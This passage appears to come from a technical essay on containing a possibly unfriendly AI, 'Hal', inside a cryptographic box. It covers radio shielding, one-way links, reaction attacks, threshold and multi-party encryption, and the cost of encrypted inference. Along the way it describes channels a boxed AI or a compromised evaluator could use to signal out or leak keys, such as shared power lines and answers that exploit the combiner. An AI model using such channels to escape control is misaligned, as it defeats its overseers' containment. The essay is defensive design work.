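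According to the NSA lectures, all red circuits should share one ground, isolated from every other ground. Isolation is more important when filters are used, because they divert unwanted signals into the ground, where the signals can travel through other branches and radiate again. Metal pipes and air ducts can also carry signals out of a room, so builders insert a nonconducting section where each one crosses the boundary. Optical fibre doesn't conduct electricity, but some fibre cables contain a steel strengthening wire that does. NSTISS treats red cables of this kind like metal ones.

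*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI data centres in a draft standard meant to protect AI models against the most capable state attackers. It bans wireless devices and puts every machine with network access to a protected model in a red zone with radio shielding and its own power conditioning. In an ordinary data centre, this includes the main computing cluster, which works on the model in plaintext. Encryption would let the operators of a box treat their largest machine as black and shield only the smaller machines that hold keys or plaintext. The standard still lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question, and this is the most important problem here.

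### What distance and shielding contribute

Engineers measure signal loss in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB of loss cuts the power by a factor of ten, so a 60 dB loss leaves a millionth of it.

Far from an antenna, the strength of a radio wave is inversely proportional to distance, and its power falls with the square of the distance. Going from 1 metre to 1 kilometre therefore costs

20·log₁₀(1000) = 60 dB.

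Close to a wire loop, the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, and the same move costs

60·log₁₀(1000) = 180 dB.

The 180 dB is a maximum, because the cube rule applies only within about λ/2π of the source, where λ is the wavelength. At higher frequencies the wavelength is shorter, so the signal starts behaving like an ordinary radio wave sooner:

| Frequency | Where the cube rule ends | Loss from 1 m to 1 km |
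|---|---|---|
| 48 kHz or lower | 1 km or farther | 180 dB |
| 1 MHz | About 48 m | About 127 dB |
| 48 MHz or higher | 1 m or closer | 60 dB |

These figures are for free space. Walls and soil usually weaken a signal further, while nearby metal can guide it. A fast processor produces plenty of emissions above 48 MHz, so the operators should count on 60 dB of attenuation, not 180.

A good shielded room adds more attenuation. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) reports that NSA 94-106, a specification for such rooms, requires up to 100 dB at 10 GHz. To meet it, a room needs shielding on all six sides, a special door, filters, and treatment of every opening for pipes and cables.

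An operator who rents a government-style secure room can't assume that it provides 100 dB of shielding, and needs to check which standard it meets. The Security Industry Association (2026) reports that the US Director of National Intelligence has ordered all secure government facilities of this kind in the country to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. In Compliance Magazine warns that the construction methods in ICD 705 don't achieve the 100 dB that NSA 94-106 requires.

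Shielding and distance complement each other. The NSA lecturer said that magnetic fields are extremely difficult to suppress but that even strong ones disappear within about 30 feet. Fast radio signals travel much farther, but a metal room blocks them well.

Suppose an antenna 1 metre from a decryptor receives a billionth of a watt at 100 MHz. Moving the antenna 1 kilometre away and putting the decryptor in a room with 100 dB of shielding would reduce the signal by 160 dB, to 10⁻²⁵ watts. An antenna at room temperature receives about 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts of thermal noise in each hertz of bandwidth, which is 40,000 times as much. If the signal repeated exactly, a listener could still bring it up to the noise level by averaging for 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, so the decryptor should run briefly and use its key only a few times. Without the shielded room, the distant antenna would receive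 10⁻¹⁵ watts, 250,000 times the noise in one hertz, so distance alone is not enough for a strong emitter.

### How a cable bypasses both

These calculations assume that the signal travels through the air. The NSA history reports that signals on power lines, telephone lines or water pipes can travel a mile or more. In one NSA test, the sounds of a keyboard reached a recorder about 25 miles away through an ordinary telephone handset a few feet from the machine. The phone system encrypted the call only after picking up the keyboard sounds, and it reproduced them faithfully at the other end.

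Suppose some of the decryptor's signal enters a power cable at a level 40 dB below the antenna reading at 1 metre, and loses another 20 dB over a kilometre of cable. These are made-up figures, but they show how the routes combine:

| Route to the evaluator | Total loss | Share of the original power |
|---|---|---|
| Through the shielded room and the air | 160 dB | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Along the power cable | 60 dB | 10⁻⁶ |

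Nearly all the power arrives through the cable, so building a second shielded room around the first or moving the decryptor another kilometre away on the same cable would make almost no difference.

Filters help, but they have to let the useful signal through. A power filter passes the slow alternating current that the machine needs, so it also passes slow changes in how much the machine draws. NSTISS doesn't consider power-line filters an assured way to suppress revealing signals. For data cables, it prefers optical isolators, which turn the signal into light and send it through a narrow tube in the shield. They can provide more than 120 dB of isolation up to 10 GHz, because no metal connects the two sides.

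Power can't easily cross a shield this way. A decryptor that runs for a few minutes can use a battery instead, with its mains cable removed. Engineers tried batteries and motor generators in the 1950s without much success, but a small modern computer is easier to power than a teleprinter room. The evaluator needs too much power to run on a battery, so the operators have to keep the red machines off its supply.

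A cable meant to carry only ciphertext can also carry plaintext. Kuhn (2002), in *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on computers*, notes that in 1960 British intelligence found high-frequency traces of plaintext on the encrypted telex cable of the French embassy in London. The NSA lecturer said such signals can "hitchhike" on an encrypted transmission and travel as far as it does. He said the NSA had no proven case in its own traffic at the time, but the embassy case shows that the danger is real. In a box, this danger applies to the link that carries ciphertext to the evaluator.

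### One kilometre as a rule of thumb

In 2026 Terrisse recommended putting computers that each hold part of a secret at least one kilometre apart, and warned that even this might not be enough. Terrisse noted that researchers have confirmed covert channels from air-gapped computers at up to 87.5 metres and suspect that some reach farther, and that Faraday cages do not reliably stop these channels.

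Terrisse chose the kilometre by judgement rather than calculation. It is reasonable for machines without special shielding, since it gives about 24 dB more attenuation than the old 200-foot zone and is slightly more than the longest distance at which the NSA reported reading a Flexowriter. But that test used 1960s equipment, and a listener with a larger antenna or more time could do better. For a decryptor in a tested 100 dB room, the isolation of its cables matters more than the exact distance.

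### A layout in seven steps

The operators fix the program's length, the number of steps, the size of the result and the time of every transfer before they start. They can then proceed as follows:

| Step | What crosses between the two sides | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the keys and encrypt Hal offline | Nothing | Machines that handle secrets work during the run, and the evaluator may pick up their signals |
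| 2. Export the data over a one-way link, then remove the link | Ciphertexts and the evaluation key | The ciphertext side can receive secrets or reactions to Hal's output |
| 3. Run the evaluator at its own site, with its own power and clock | Nothing | The evaluator's emissions may depend on the key or on plaintext |
| 4. Return a fixed amount of data at a fixed time | The encrypted result | A compromised evaluator can send extra ciphertexts for decryption |
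| 5. Unplug the evaluator and clear its storage | Nothing | The evaluator may pick up the decryptor's signals and pass them on |
| 6. Decrypt in a shielded room | Nothing | A listener may record the key in use |
| 7. Destroy the parts that held the key | Nothing | A thief who finds the key can decrypt recordings of the run |

Before the run, the red side makes the keys, encrypts Hal and every input Hal will receive, and then switches off everything that handled a secret. The operators still have to keep the secret key until step 6, unless they divide it among several machines. Paper is a good place to keep it because it has no emissions. A key of 4096 coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1, takes about 6,500 bits, or about 1,600 hexadecimal digits, which fit on one page. The operators would have to count the printer among the parts that held the key.

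A simple one-way link for the export is an optical fibre with only a light source at the red end and only a detector at the black end. Data can't travel back because the black end has no light source. US federal security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, also mention hardware that enforces one-way flow.

The black end should read the light pulses as 0s and 1s, store them and write them out again with its own timing. This removes any plaintext carried by small variations in the brightness or timing of the original pulses. NSTISS lists isolators that retime digital signals in a similar way. The receiver that detects the original pulses should be a separate machine, and the operators should switch it off before the run.

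Disks can carry the ciphertexts instead of a long fibre. With n = 4096 and a modulus q of about 110 bits, one ciphertext takes about 110 kilobytes, so the 120 million ciphertexts for a trillion one-byte weights would fill roughly 14 terabytes. Transferring them would take about 31 hours over a link of one gigabit per second, or one trip with a few disks. The disks should be new and should never return to the red side.

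The evaluator's site has its own transformer, cooling and ground, with no cable to the red site. It also needs its own clock, because a shared clock signal would add another wire between the two sides, and getting the time from a network server requires a two-way connection. An ordinary quartz clock in the evaluator is accurate enough. Staff start and stop the machine according to the written schedule.

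The evaluator doesn't need a shield to contain its own emissions, but one may still be useful for keeping outside signals away from its wiring. If the operators can afford only one shielded room, it should enclose the red machines.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave a protected area, so that a model's weights can't escape even if other defences fail. A box can use the same idea for the return link. At 250 bits per second, one 110-kilobyte ciphertext takes about an hour to send. This limits how many ciphertexts a compromised evaluator can submit, but not what they contain, so the red side still needs evidence that the result came from the agreed computation before it decrypts anything.

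**Decryption.** In Christiano's scheme, the operators decrypt the one-bit result of the friendliness test before they run the new AI. This order is awkward here because the evaluator would have to start again after the key holder decrypted the result, and starting again would reveal the bit.

The evaluator can avoid this with the same method that blanks out a failed answer. It multiplies every bit of the new AI's code by the encrypted test result and runs the resulting code either way. If the test failed, the code is all zeros, which the interpreter can treat as instructions to do nothing. The operators then decrypt only once, after both runs. However, the evaluator has to do the computation for the second run even when Hal has failed.

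### When two one-way links form a loop

The layout has a one-way link from red to black and another from black to red. If both stay connected, each side can respond to the other. The evaluator returns a result, the red side decrypts it, and the next export depends on what the red side found. Hal's operators might send a new input, or the export might just be delayed by an hour. Either response would let someone who controls the evaluator carry out a reaction attack.

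Write R₀ for the state of the red side before the run, B₁ for the state of the black side during it, and R₁ for the red side after it has decrypted the result. The intended flow is

R₀ → B₁ → R₁.

If the export link still works at the end, the flow can continue to B₂, a later state of the black side that depends on decrypted output. To prevent this, the operators remove the export link before they connect the return link, so that returned data cannot affect what was exported.

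A loop can also run through a channel that nobody installed as a link. For example, a guard may see the red staff celebrating and tell the evaluator's staff, or both sites may send fault reports to the same maintenance company. If the operators want a second run that depends on the first result, they should make new keys and treat the second run as a new installation.

### Separation in time

Running the two sides at different times prevents their signals from mixing during operation, but a machine can still retain information and leak it later. If the operators generate keys on the evaluator a week before the run, the keys will probably be gone from the processor's caches by then but may still be on the disk.

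Overwriting a file may not remove it. Solid-state drives spread new data over different memory cells to reduce wear, so the old version can survive in cells that the computer no longer lists. Network cards and storage controllers have their own memory. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small second computer that keeps logs and keeps running after the main processor has shut down. Step 5 therefore requires unplugging such a server, not just switching it off.

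The safest plan is to use separate machines and never move a part from the red side to the black side. A part may move from black to red, since the red side is allowed to hold ciphertext, but it then counts as red permanently.

If the operators delete the evaluator's ciphertexts before they bring out the secret key, a thief who gets the key at step 6 won't find Hal on the evaluator's disks. But they can't delete recordings that outsiders made during the run, so they still have to destroy the key at the end. That means burning a page and shredding the decryptor's memory chips, which costs little compared with the rest of the installation.

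### Checking that the layout works

An inspector can measure a room's shielding directly, usually by placing a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, then comparing the reading with one taken without the wall. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, from In Compliance Magazine, presents measurements of finished rooms made with IEEE 299, a standard test procedure. A single test before the run isn't enough, because seals wear out and people change their habits. The NSA lecturer mentioned a shielded room for the Navy's computers where the staff kept the door open most of the time.

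Testing each machine separately isn't enough. NSTISS warns that a system can emit revealing signals even if all its parts meet the limits, because cables and grounds connect them in new ways. In the 1960s, the Army set up a prototype of its COMLOGNET network at Fort Monmouth, tested the whole system, and corrected the weaknesses it found. The NSA lecturer said that five copies of the same machine may radiate differently, and that one machine's emissions may change from day to day with humidity or age. The operators of a box should therefore test the actual machines several times in their final positions.

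The most relevant test is to look for the red side's secrets at the evaluator. In each trial, the operators use a throwaway key and have the decryptor process one of two chosen messages, picked at random, while the evaluator runs the same fixed computation. They record the evaluator's radiation and the signals on its power line, and train a classifier to tell which message the decryptor had. The test deliberately breaks the rule in step 5, so it checks the isolation under harder conditions than a real run.

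With N test decryptions, half for each message, the difference between the classifier's success rates has a statistical error of about 1/√N. Ten thousand decryptions can reveal a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points, and a million can reveal one of about a quarter of a point. The test can prove that a layout is bad but not that it's good, because a better antenna or classifier may find a leak that the test missed.

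One-way links are easier to check. An inspector can open both ends and confirm that the receiving end has no light source and that no other fibre or metal cable runs alongside the link. Tracing every pipe, duct and ground wire takes longer, but it requires no special trust in the software.

The contents of the export are harder to verify, because a proper ciphertext looks like random numbers and an inspector who reads the file can't tell whether a compromised machine has hidden the secret key in it. The operators could give the same random seed to two separately built machines and export the file only if their outputs are identical. This would catch a change in one machine, but two machines would then hold the key, and both would need to be shielded and eventually destroyed.

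People need checking too. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorized people to be present in a red zone at all times. The same rule would make sense when someone removes the export link, unplugs the evaluator or burns the key, because an inspector who arrives later can't confirm that these steps happened in the right order.

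## Splitting the key so that no machine holds it

In the layout above, one machine makes the secret key and another later decrypts with it, so a listener has to succeed against only one of them. Threshold homomorphic encryption removes this weakness by giving each of several machines a share of the key, which they use to decrypt together without assembling it.

### Making a key that nobody has

The machines first agree on a public random polynomial a. Machine i then draws its own small secret sᵢ and error eᵢ, and publishes

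bᵢ = a·sᵢ + eᵢ (mod q).

Adding up the published values gives

b₁ + … + bₙ = a·(s₁ + … + sₙ) + (e₁ + … + eₙ) (mod q),

which is a public key for s = s₁ + … + sₙ, although no machine has computed s. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) describes this procedure for CKKS. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), the sites take turns adding to a joint public key, and each keeps only its own share. A medical survival model fitted this way matched the unencrypted calculation to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹² in every coefficient.

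The evaluation key takes more work because it contains s². With two machines, s² = s₁² + 2s₁s₂ + s₂², and neither machine can compute s₁s₂ alone. One machine can publish encryptions of its secret, and the other can multiply them by its own secret without decrypting them.

An attacker who learns every share except sₙ can subtract the known shares' contributions from the public key, leaving a·sₙ + eₙ. Recovering sₙ from this is an ordinary LWE problem, so the key is still about as hard to find as a normal one. Each machine probably leaks its share the way SEAL leaks a whole key, but an attacker now has to record every machine.

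Some threshold schemes don't remove the first target. *Tulva* relies on a trusted dealer, a machine that makes the whole key and hands out the shares. The paper leaves efficient key generation without a dealer to future work, so a box built on its scheme would still need a shielded room for the dealer.

### One ciphertext, three partial decryptions

The earlier toy ciphertext had q = 64, Δ = 32, a = (17, 40, 9) and b = 60, with the key s = (1, 0, 1). Suppose a dealer splits s into three shares and gives one to each of three machines. The first two shares are random, and the third is chosen so that all three add up to s modulo 64. Each machine multiplies a by its share, adds fresh noise and sends the result, called its partial decryption, to a machine called the combiner.

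| | Share | a·share (mod 64) | Noise | Partial decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | (23, 50, 11) | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Machine 2 | (40, 7, 61) | 37 | −2 | 35 |
| Machine 3 | (2, 7, 57) | 59 | 4 | 63 |

The combiner adds the three results to get 159, or 31 modulo 64, and computes 60 − 31 = 29. The nearest multiple of 32 is 32, so the message is 1.

Suppose machine 1 broadcasts its entire memory. The listener learns (23, 50, 11), but all eight possible keys are still equally likely, because the other two shares could combine with this one to give any of them. Even if the listener also learns machine 2's share, exactly one value of the remaining share fits each key. Machine 1 therefore passes the simulation test on its own, since a simulator can replace machine 1's share with random numbers.

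Without the noise, machine 1's result of 58 would give an exact linear equation in its share, and anyone who saw its results for a few ciphertexts could work out the share. The noise also hides the ciphertext's own error. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) notes that this error would otherwise help to reveal the key. As with published CKKS results, the noise must be far larger than the error, so q must be larger too.

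Many schemes let any t of the K machines decrypt, in case some fail. In tests of *Tulva* with 512 machines, any 16 could decrypt. Each spent 3.7 milliseconds on the step that uses its share, after half a second of public preparation. Letting a subset decrypt suits a service that has to stay available. A box would do better to require every machine, since a listener would otherwise need only 16 shares. If every machine were required, the operators would lose the answer if they lost one share, but they could also destroy the key by destroying any one share.

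### Where the plaintext comes back

The combiner obtains the message in plaintext. The survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) describes a designated party that does this, but in *Tulva* anyone with the ciphertext and t partial decryptions can do it. The evaluator's ciphertexts count as public in a box, so t partial decryptions are as sensitive as Hal's answer. The links that carry them therefore belong on the red side. The machine that encrypts Hal still handles Hal's code in plaintext.

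The combiner doesn't hold a key, which is an improvement. If Hal's answer exploits a bug in the combiner, it can take over the combiner but can't decrypt a copy of Hal.

Splitting the key doesn't by itself stop reaction attacks, because the machines together still decrypt any ciphertext they accept. The security proof of *Tulva* covers only ciphertexts that come from honest encryption and evaluation. But the operators can have each machine check separately that a ciphertext came from the agreed computation. If decryption requires every share, an attacker then has to get past every machine's check.

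They should also avoid distributed bootstrapping, because it would keep the red machines in use throughout the run. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* describes this method, in which the holders of the key shares refresh ciphertexts by decrypting them in masked form.

A greater danger is a small leak from every machine at once. The proof for *Tulva* assumes that the attacker has up to t − 1 complete shares and that the other machines don't leak theirs. Suppose each machine in the example leaks only the lowest bit of each number in its share. For the first entry, these bits are 1, 0 and 0. Their sum is odd, so the key entry is 1. For the second entry, the bits are 0, 1 and 1. Their sum is even, so the key entry is 0. For the third, they are 1, 1 and 1, so the key entry is 1. The attacker now has the whole key after learning 3 of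 the 18 bits in each share. The attack works this neatly because 64 is even, but it shows that machines sharing a power line can leak a key that would stay secret even if two of them leaked their entire shares.

### Terrisse's three machines

In July 2026 Terrisse proposed replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, which splits the whole computation among several machines. The machines compute on shares of data that none of them can read. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson and, independently, Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård discovered general protocols for this in the 1980s. Terrisse used a simplified version of the second group's protocol.

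The operator hides each secret number in a straight line. To share the secret 2 modulo 11, the operator picks a random slope, say 5, and forms the line 2 + 5x. Machines 1, 2 and 3 get the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 1 and 6 modulo 11. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through that point.

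To add two secrets, each machine adds its two shares. Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola, and further multiplications would make the curve too complicated for three points to determine. The machines therefore move the product back onto a line in three steps:

1. Each machine shares a random number on a parabola and again on a line. They add these shares to get a random mask that no machine knows, here 8, on both kinds of curve.
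2. They add the parabola version to the product and reveal the result. In the example this is 6 + 8, or 3 modulo 11, which tells them nothing about the product.
3. Each machine subtracts its point on the line version from 3, which leaves a share of 6 on a line.

The table shows this for 2 and 3, with all numbers modulo 11:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
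| Shares of 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Shares of 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Sum | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Product, on a parabola | 7 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Mask, on a parabola | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Product plus mask | 10 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Mask, on a line | 1 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Product, back on a line | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Addition and multiplication are enough to run any program on shares of its code, but two machines would not be enough to do this. *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* searched every two-bit function and found that two machines that don't communicate can compute only those built from XOR, the operation that returns 1 when its inputs differ. Letting the machines communicate doesn't help if neither may learn anything, even with unlimited computing power.

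The same post explains why Terrisse's first plan failed. In the quantum scheme, one basic operation changed the ciphertext only if a hidden bit was 1, so anyone running the program could learn the bit by checking whether the ciphertext had changed.

### What the three machines trade away

The main attraction is that secrecy doesn't depend on any hard mathematical problem. One machine's share contains no information about the secret, so neither unlimited computing power nor a better lattice algorithm would help someone who has only that share.

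Terrisse's program is also fast. It ran cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. On a row of 256 cells, it ran about 133,000 steps per second with a rule that needs only XOR, and about 4,000 with one that also needs multiplication. A large pattern in Conway's Game of Life took about one second per step, roughly three times as long as in the unprotected version.

These speeds come from one program that keeps the three machines' shares in separate lists, so they don't include network delay. Machines a kilometre apart, as Terrisse recommends, would wait at least 3.3 microseconds for each round of multiplications. A program with a billion sequential rounds would wait about 55 minutes in total, even with perfect network equipment. The demonstration shows that the arithmetic works, but it can't test the isolation, because anyone who reads that program's memory gets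 every share.

These machines need much better isolation than a homomorphic evaluator does. Terrisse argues that the program can't have a dangerous effect at any one machine, because an observer of that machine learns nothing about the program. This is correct for each machine separately, but it doesn't show that the installation as a whole is safe. In the table, the values 7 from machine 1 and 1 from machine 2 determine the line and give the secret, 2. A listener with an antenna beside each of two machines could recover Hal's code and everything Hal computes. Hal chooses the hidden values, so it could also signal to anything that responds to both machines at once, such as a shared power supply.

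The links between the machines also need protection, because the protocol assumes that nobody else can read the traffic on them. Encrypting that traffic with an ordinary cipher would bring back a hardness assumption. A one-time pad would not, but it needs a secret random key as long as all the traffic it encrypts.

Adding machines lets the scheme tolerate more leaks. With five machines and a suitable curve, any two can leak everything they hold without revealing a secret. The simplified protocol also assumes that every machine follows its instructions. A compromised machine could change a result by altering its share, and the original protocol has extra steps to deal with this.

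Plaintext still appears on the machine that splits Hal's code into shares and on the one that reconstructs the answer. Both need as much shielding as the machines that encrypt and decrypt in a homomorphic box. But there is no long-lived key to steal, and a leak during reconstruction exposes the answer but not Hal's code.

For a box, this looks like a poor trade. It removes the need for the LWE assumption, which cryptographers have studied for two decades, and makes the security of the whole run depend on physical isolation that nobody can fully verify. It would make more sense for someone who has three well-separated sites and mainly fears a mathematical breakthrough.

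### Computing with a key that leaks

Leakage-resilient cryptography tries to keep machines that hold secrets safe even if they leak a little. It mostly builds on Micali and Reyzin's premise that only computation leaks. In the usual version, a program runs in separate steps, and after each step the attacker may learn the answer to any question about the data used in that step, if the answer fits within a fixed number of bits.

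Juma and Vahlis (2010), in *On Protecting Cryptographic Keys Against Continual Leakage*, used homomorphic encryption to protect a key against repeated leaks from the machine that uses it. Roughly, one part of the machine holds the protected key only in encrypted form and computes on it homomorphically, while another part holds the secret key for that encryption. Because the two parts work in different steps, no single leakage query can cover both a ciphertext and the key that decrypts it. The machine keeps replacing the ciphertexts and their key, so small leaks don't add up. A small component, assumed not to leak, supplies random values and never handles the protected key.

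This approach can tolerate only a little leakage unless the encryption is exceptionally strong. An attacker could guess L leaked bits by trying all 2ᴸ possibilities, so the proof requires that nobody can break the encryption in about that much time. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2012), in *How to Compute in the Presence of Leakage*, note that if the encryption is secure only against polynomial-time attackers, L grows as the logarithm of the security parameter. For a parameter of 128, that suggests around seven bits per step. By comparison, a single recording of SEAL's key generation revealed most of a key of roughly 6,500 bits.

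Other schemes tolerate more, under different conditions:

| Scheme | Leakage it tolerates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Juma and Vahlis | L bits per step | Homomorphic encryption that resists about 2ᴸ work, and a leak-free component |
| Goldwasser and Rothblum, first version | A constant fraction of the security parameter per step | A hardness assumption, a leak-free component and a leak-free setup |
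| Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2012 version | Nearly the security parameter per step | Only that leaks come from one step at a time |
| Brakerski and colleagues | Almost the whole key between updates, but only a logarithmic number of bits during an update | Regular key updates |

*Securing Computation Against Continuous Leakage*, Goldwasser and Rothblum's first version, converts the program during an initial stage when no side-channel attack is possible, so the operators would need a shielded room for that stage. The 2012 version needs no special hardware or hardness assumption. In *Cryptography Resilient to Continual Memory Leakage*, Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues allow for an attacker who can probe the entire memory, so their scheme also covers keys that are not in use.

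Goldwasser and Rothblum cite an observation by Russell Impagliazzo that certain programs cannot be protected if the attacker gets even one bit per run and that bit can depend on everything inside the machine. A shared power line is worrying because it combines signals from many parts of the machine at once.

These limits are measured in bits, but the operators of a box don't know how skilled its listeners are. Even if today's best classifier extracts only five bits from a recording, an AI might extract 500, and testing with known attacks can't rule this out.

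Claude Shannon's theory of communication implies that a signal of power P, in noise of N₀ watts per hertz, carries at most P/(N₀·ln 2) bits per second, however skilled the listener is. In the earlier example of a shielded decryptor one kilometre away, P was 10⁻²⁵ watts and N₀ was 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts per hertz, so the limit was about three bits per day. A larger or colder antenna would raise this limit.

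The forgotten power cable in the same example delivered 10⁻¹⁵ watts, which allows up to 360,000 bits per second, enough to leak a whole key in about a fiftieth of a second. Leakage-resilient methods would therefore help only in a middle range, where the shielding is too weak to stop the leak but good enough to guarantee that it stays small. These methods add little in a well-shielded room that the operators use for ten minutes.

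### Keys that open only one thing

Goldwasser and Rothblum describe obfuscation as the extreme case of leakage resilience, in which the attacker gets the complete program and still can't learn its secrets. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano suggests destroying the key and keeping only a replacement that decrypts an approved output, which requires something like obfuscation.

The replacement could be an obfuscated program with the real key inside. The program would decrypt a ciphertext only if it came from the agreed computation, and would release the message only if the message passed the friendliness test.

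In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program so well that its code reveals no more than running it would. This doesn't rule out obfuscating the particular program a box needs. Cryptographers have since constructed a weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that two equally long programs with the same behaviour look alike after obfuscation. It is far too slow for practical use. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes combining it with a split key. Custodians hold n shares, and any m of them can submit or receive plaintext through an obfuscated program that never exposes the key. If the AI misbehaves, they destroy enough shares to make the AI unusable. With nine shares and a quorum of five, they must destroy five. The custodians have to read the AI's output to judge its behaviour, so they remain exposed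 to whatever it writes.

Functional encryption is closer to what a box needs. A key for a function f lets its holder compute f(x) from an encryption of x but learn nothing else about x. The operators would choose an f that runs Hal for a fixed number of steps, applies the test to the answer, and returns the answer if it passes or zeros if it fails. They would encrypt Hal, make the key for f, and destroy the master key, which can decrypt everything.

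*FHE can't save us* describes a similar rule for AI development, in which the operators decrypt a model only if it meets safety criteria they set beforehand. If it fails, they delete it and learn only that it failed. With ordinary homomorphic encryption, the rule holds only if the key holder chooses to follow it, since the same key can decrypt a model that failed. Functional encryption would enforce the rule mathematically.

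A functional encryption scheme based on LWE has existed since 2012. It guarantees security only for one function key, or for a number of keys fixed in advance. That would seriously limit a public service, but a box needs only one key. The ciphertext grows with the depth of the computation but not with its total size.

This would also change which machines need shielding. Under a strong definition of security, an efficient simulator can produce the ciphertext and the function key from f(x) and public information. The data on the machine running Hal and the machine's emissions therefore reveal no more than the approved answer, or only zeros if Hal fails the test. The operators could run Hal and obtain the answer on one unshielded machine, unless the answer had to stay secret.

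The operators would still need the shielded room to make the keys and encrypt Hal, because a listener who recovered the master key there could decrypt everything. They would also have to write the test into f before the run, and could not correct a mistake after destroying the master key.

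## Whether encryption is worth its cost once the key needs a shielded room

A homomorphic box needs a shielded room for the machines that handle the key and the plaintext. If the operators trust that room with the key, they could run the AI there unencrypted, at full speed and without an evaluator.

There is a strong case against encrypting Hal if the key needs a shielded room. Whoever gets the key can read Hal's code and everything Hal computed, so a room that is safe enough for the key ought to be safe enough for Hal. Hal's code has to be in the room in plaintext anyway when the operators encrypt it. Encryption also doesn't protect people from an answer they read at the end, and it adds new ways to fail, such as reaction attacks or a flaw in the LWE assumption.

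Encryption can even make Hal easier to steal. Suppose a thief's antenna just outside the room would receive a billionth of a watt without shielding. With 100 dB of shielding, it receives 10⁻¹⁹ watts, which can carry at most 36 bits per second by Shannon's limit. A 6,500-bit key could leak in about three minutes, and the thief could then decrypt everything the evaluator has radiated. If Hal ran unencrypted in the same room, stealing its trillion one-byte weights would take at least 7,000 years.

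### What runs in the room, and for how long

Even if the key needs a shielded room, shielding a decryptor is very different from shielding an unencrypted AI. The decryptor multiplies one ciphertext by the key, rounds the result, writes a fixed number of bytes and shuts down. An unencrypted AI would run for weeks or months, and its own computation would shape what the machine emits.

| | Decryptor | Unencrypted AI |
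|---|---|---|
| Time in operation | About 10 seconds | 30 days |
| Most that the listener at the wall could receive | 360 bits | 93 million bits |
| Software to check | Perhaps a few hundred lines, on a minimal system | An operating system, drivers and model software, plus weights that nobody can audit |
| Plaintext that Hal controls | Between one bit and 8192 bytes | Everything it computes, at every step |

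The second row assumes both machines radiate equally, but the AI's hardware would be much larger and would probably radiate more. The decryptor's 360 bits are also far fewer than the 6,500 bits in a key, although lattice methods can use partial knowledge.

An encrypted box contains a large program, the evaluator. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an FHE system for GPUs whose compiler and runtime total about 36,000 lines. A bug in that code could make the answer wrong, but if the code handles only ciphertext, the operators don't have to check it for leaks.

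Encrypting Hal takes longer than ten seconds. If each of the 120 million polynomials takes one millisecond, the job would keep one processor core busy for 33 hours. But Hal is only a file during encryption and can't act.

### What encrypted computation costs

The reply is useful only if somebody can afford the encrypted run. *The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI*, a 2024 post, argues that nobody can. It puts the overhead of FHE at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times ordinary computation. In its most optimistic scenario, special hardware cuts the overhead to ten times or less, but manufacturers would still need years to make enough chips.

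Recent measurements on language models fall in the lower part of that range. Jayashankar and colleagues timed Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, as it processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) time the same task. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long the same model takes to generate one new token by adding up the measured times of its parts.

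| Task | Source | Hardware | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 128 tokens | Jayashankar and colleagues | One B200 GPU | 241 s | 0.02 s | About 12,000 |
| Read 128 tokens | Fan and colleagues | One H100 GPU | 366 s | 0.03 s | About 12,000 |
| Read 128 tokens | You and colleagues | One H100 GPU | 94.5 s | 0.03 s | About 3,000 |
| Write one token | Yu and colleagues | One A100 GPU | 311 s | About 0.008 s | About 40,000 |

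The unencrypted reading times come from Jayashankar and colleagues. The writing time is a rough calculation based on the GPU having to read about 16 gigabytes of weights for each token at 2 terabytes per second.

Writing is slower than reading because the model produces one token at a time. A CKKS ciphertext in these systems can hold 32,768 numbers, but some steps in writing a token use only a few of them. Division is especially wasteful because CKKS can only approximate it through a long series of multiplications. Yu and colleagues convert such values to TFHE, which looks up the answer in a table, and then convert them back. This cut the time per token from 8.2 minutes with *Cachemir* (2026), which uses CKKS throughout, to 5.2 minutes.

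Homomorphic encryption slows ordinary programs much more than neural networks. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that TFHE can take 30 seconds to multiply two 16-bit numbers bit by bit. A normal processor takes about a nanosecond, so the encrypted multiplication is around 30 billion times slower. The 2024 post's upper figure of a million is therefore far too low for this kind of work. Its own example, nine seconds to multiply two 32-bit numbers, implies a slowdown in the billions.

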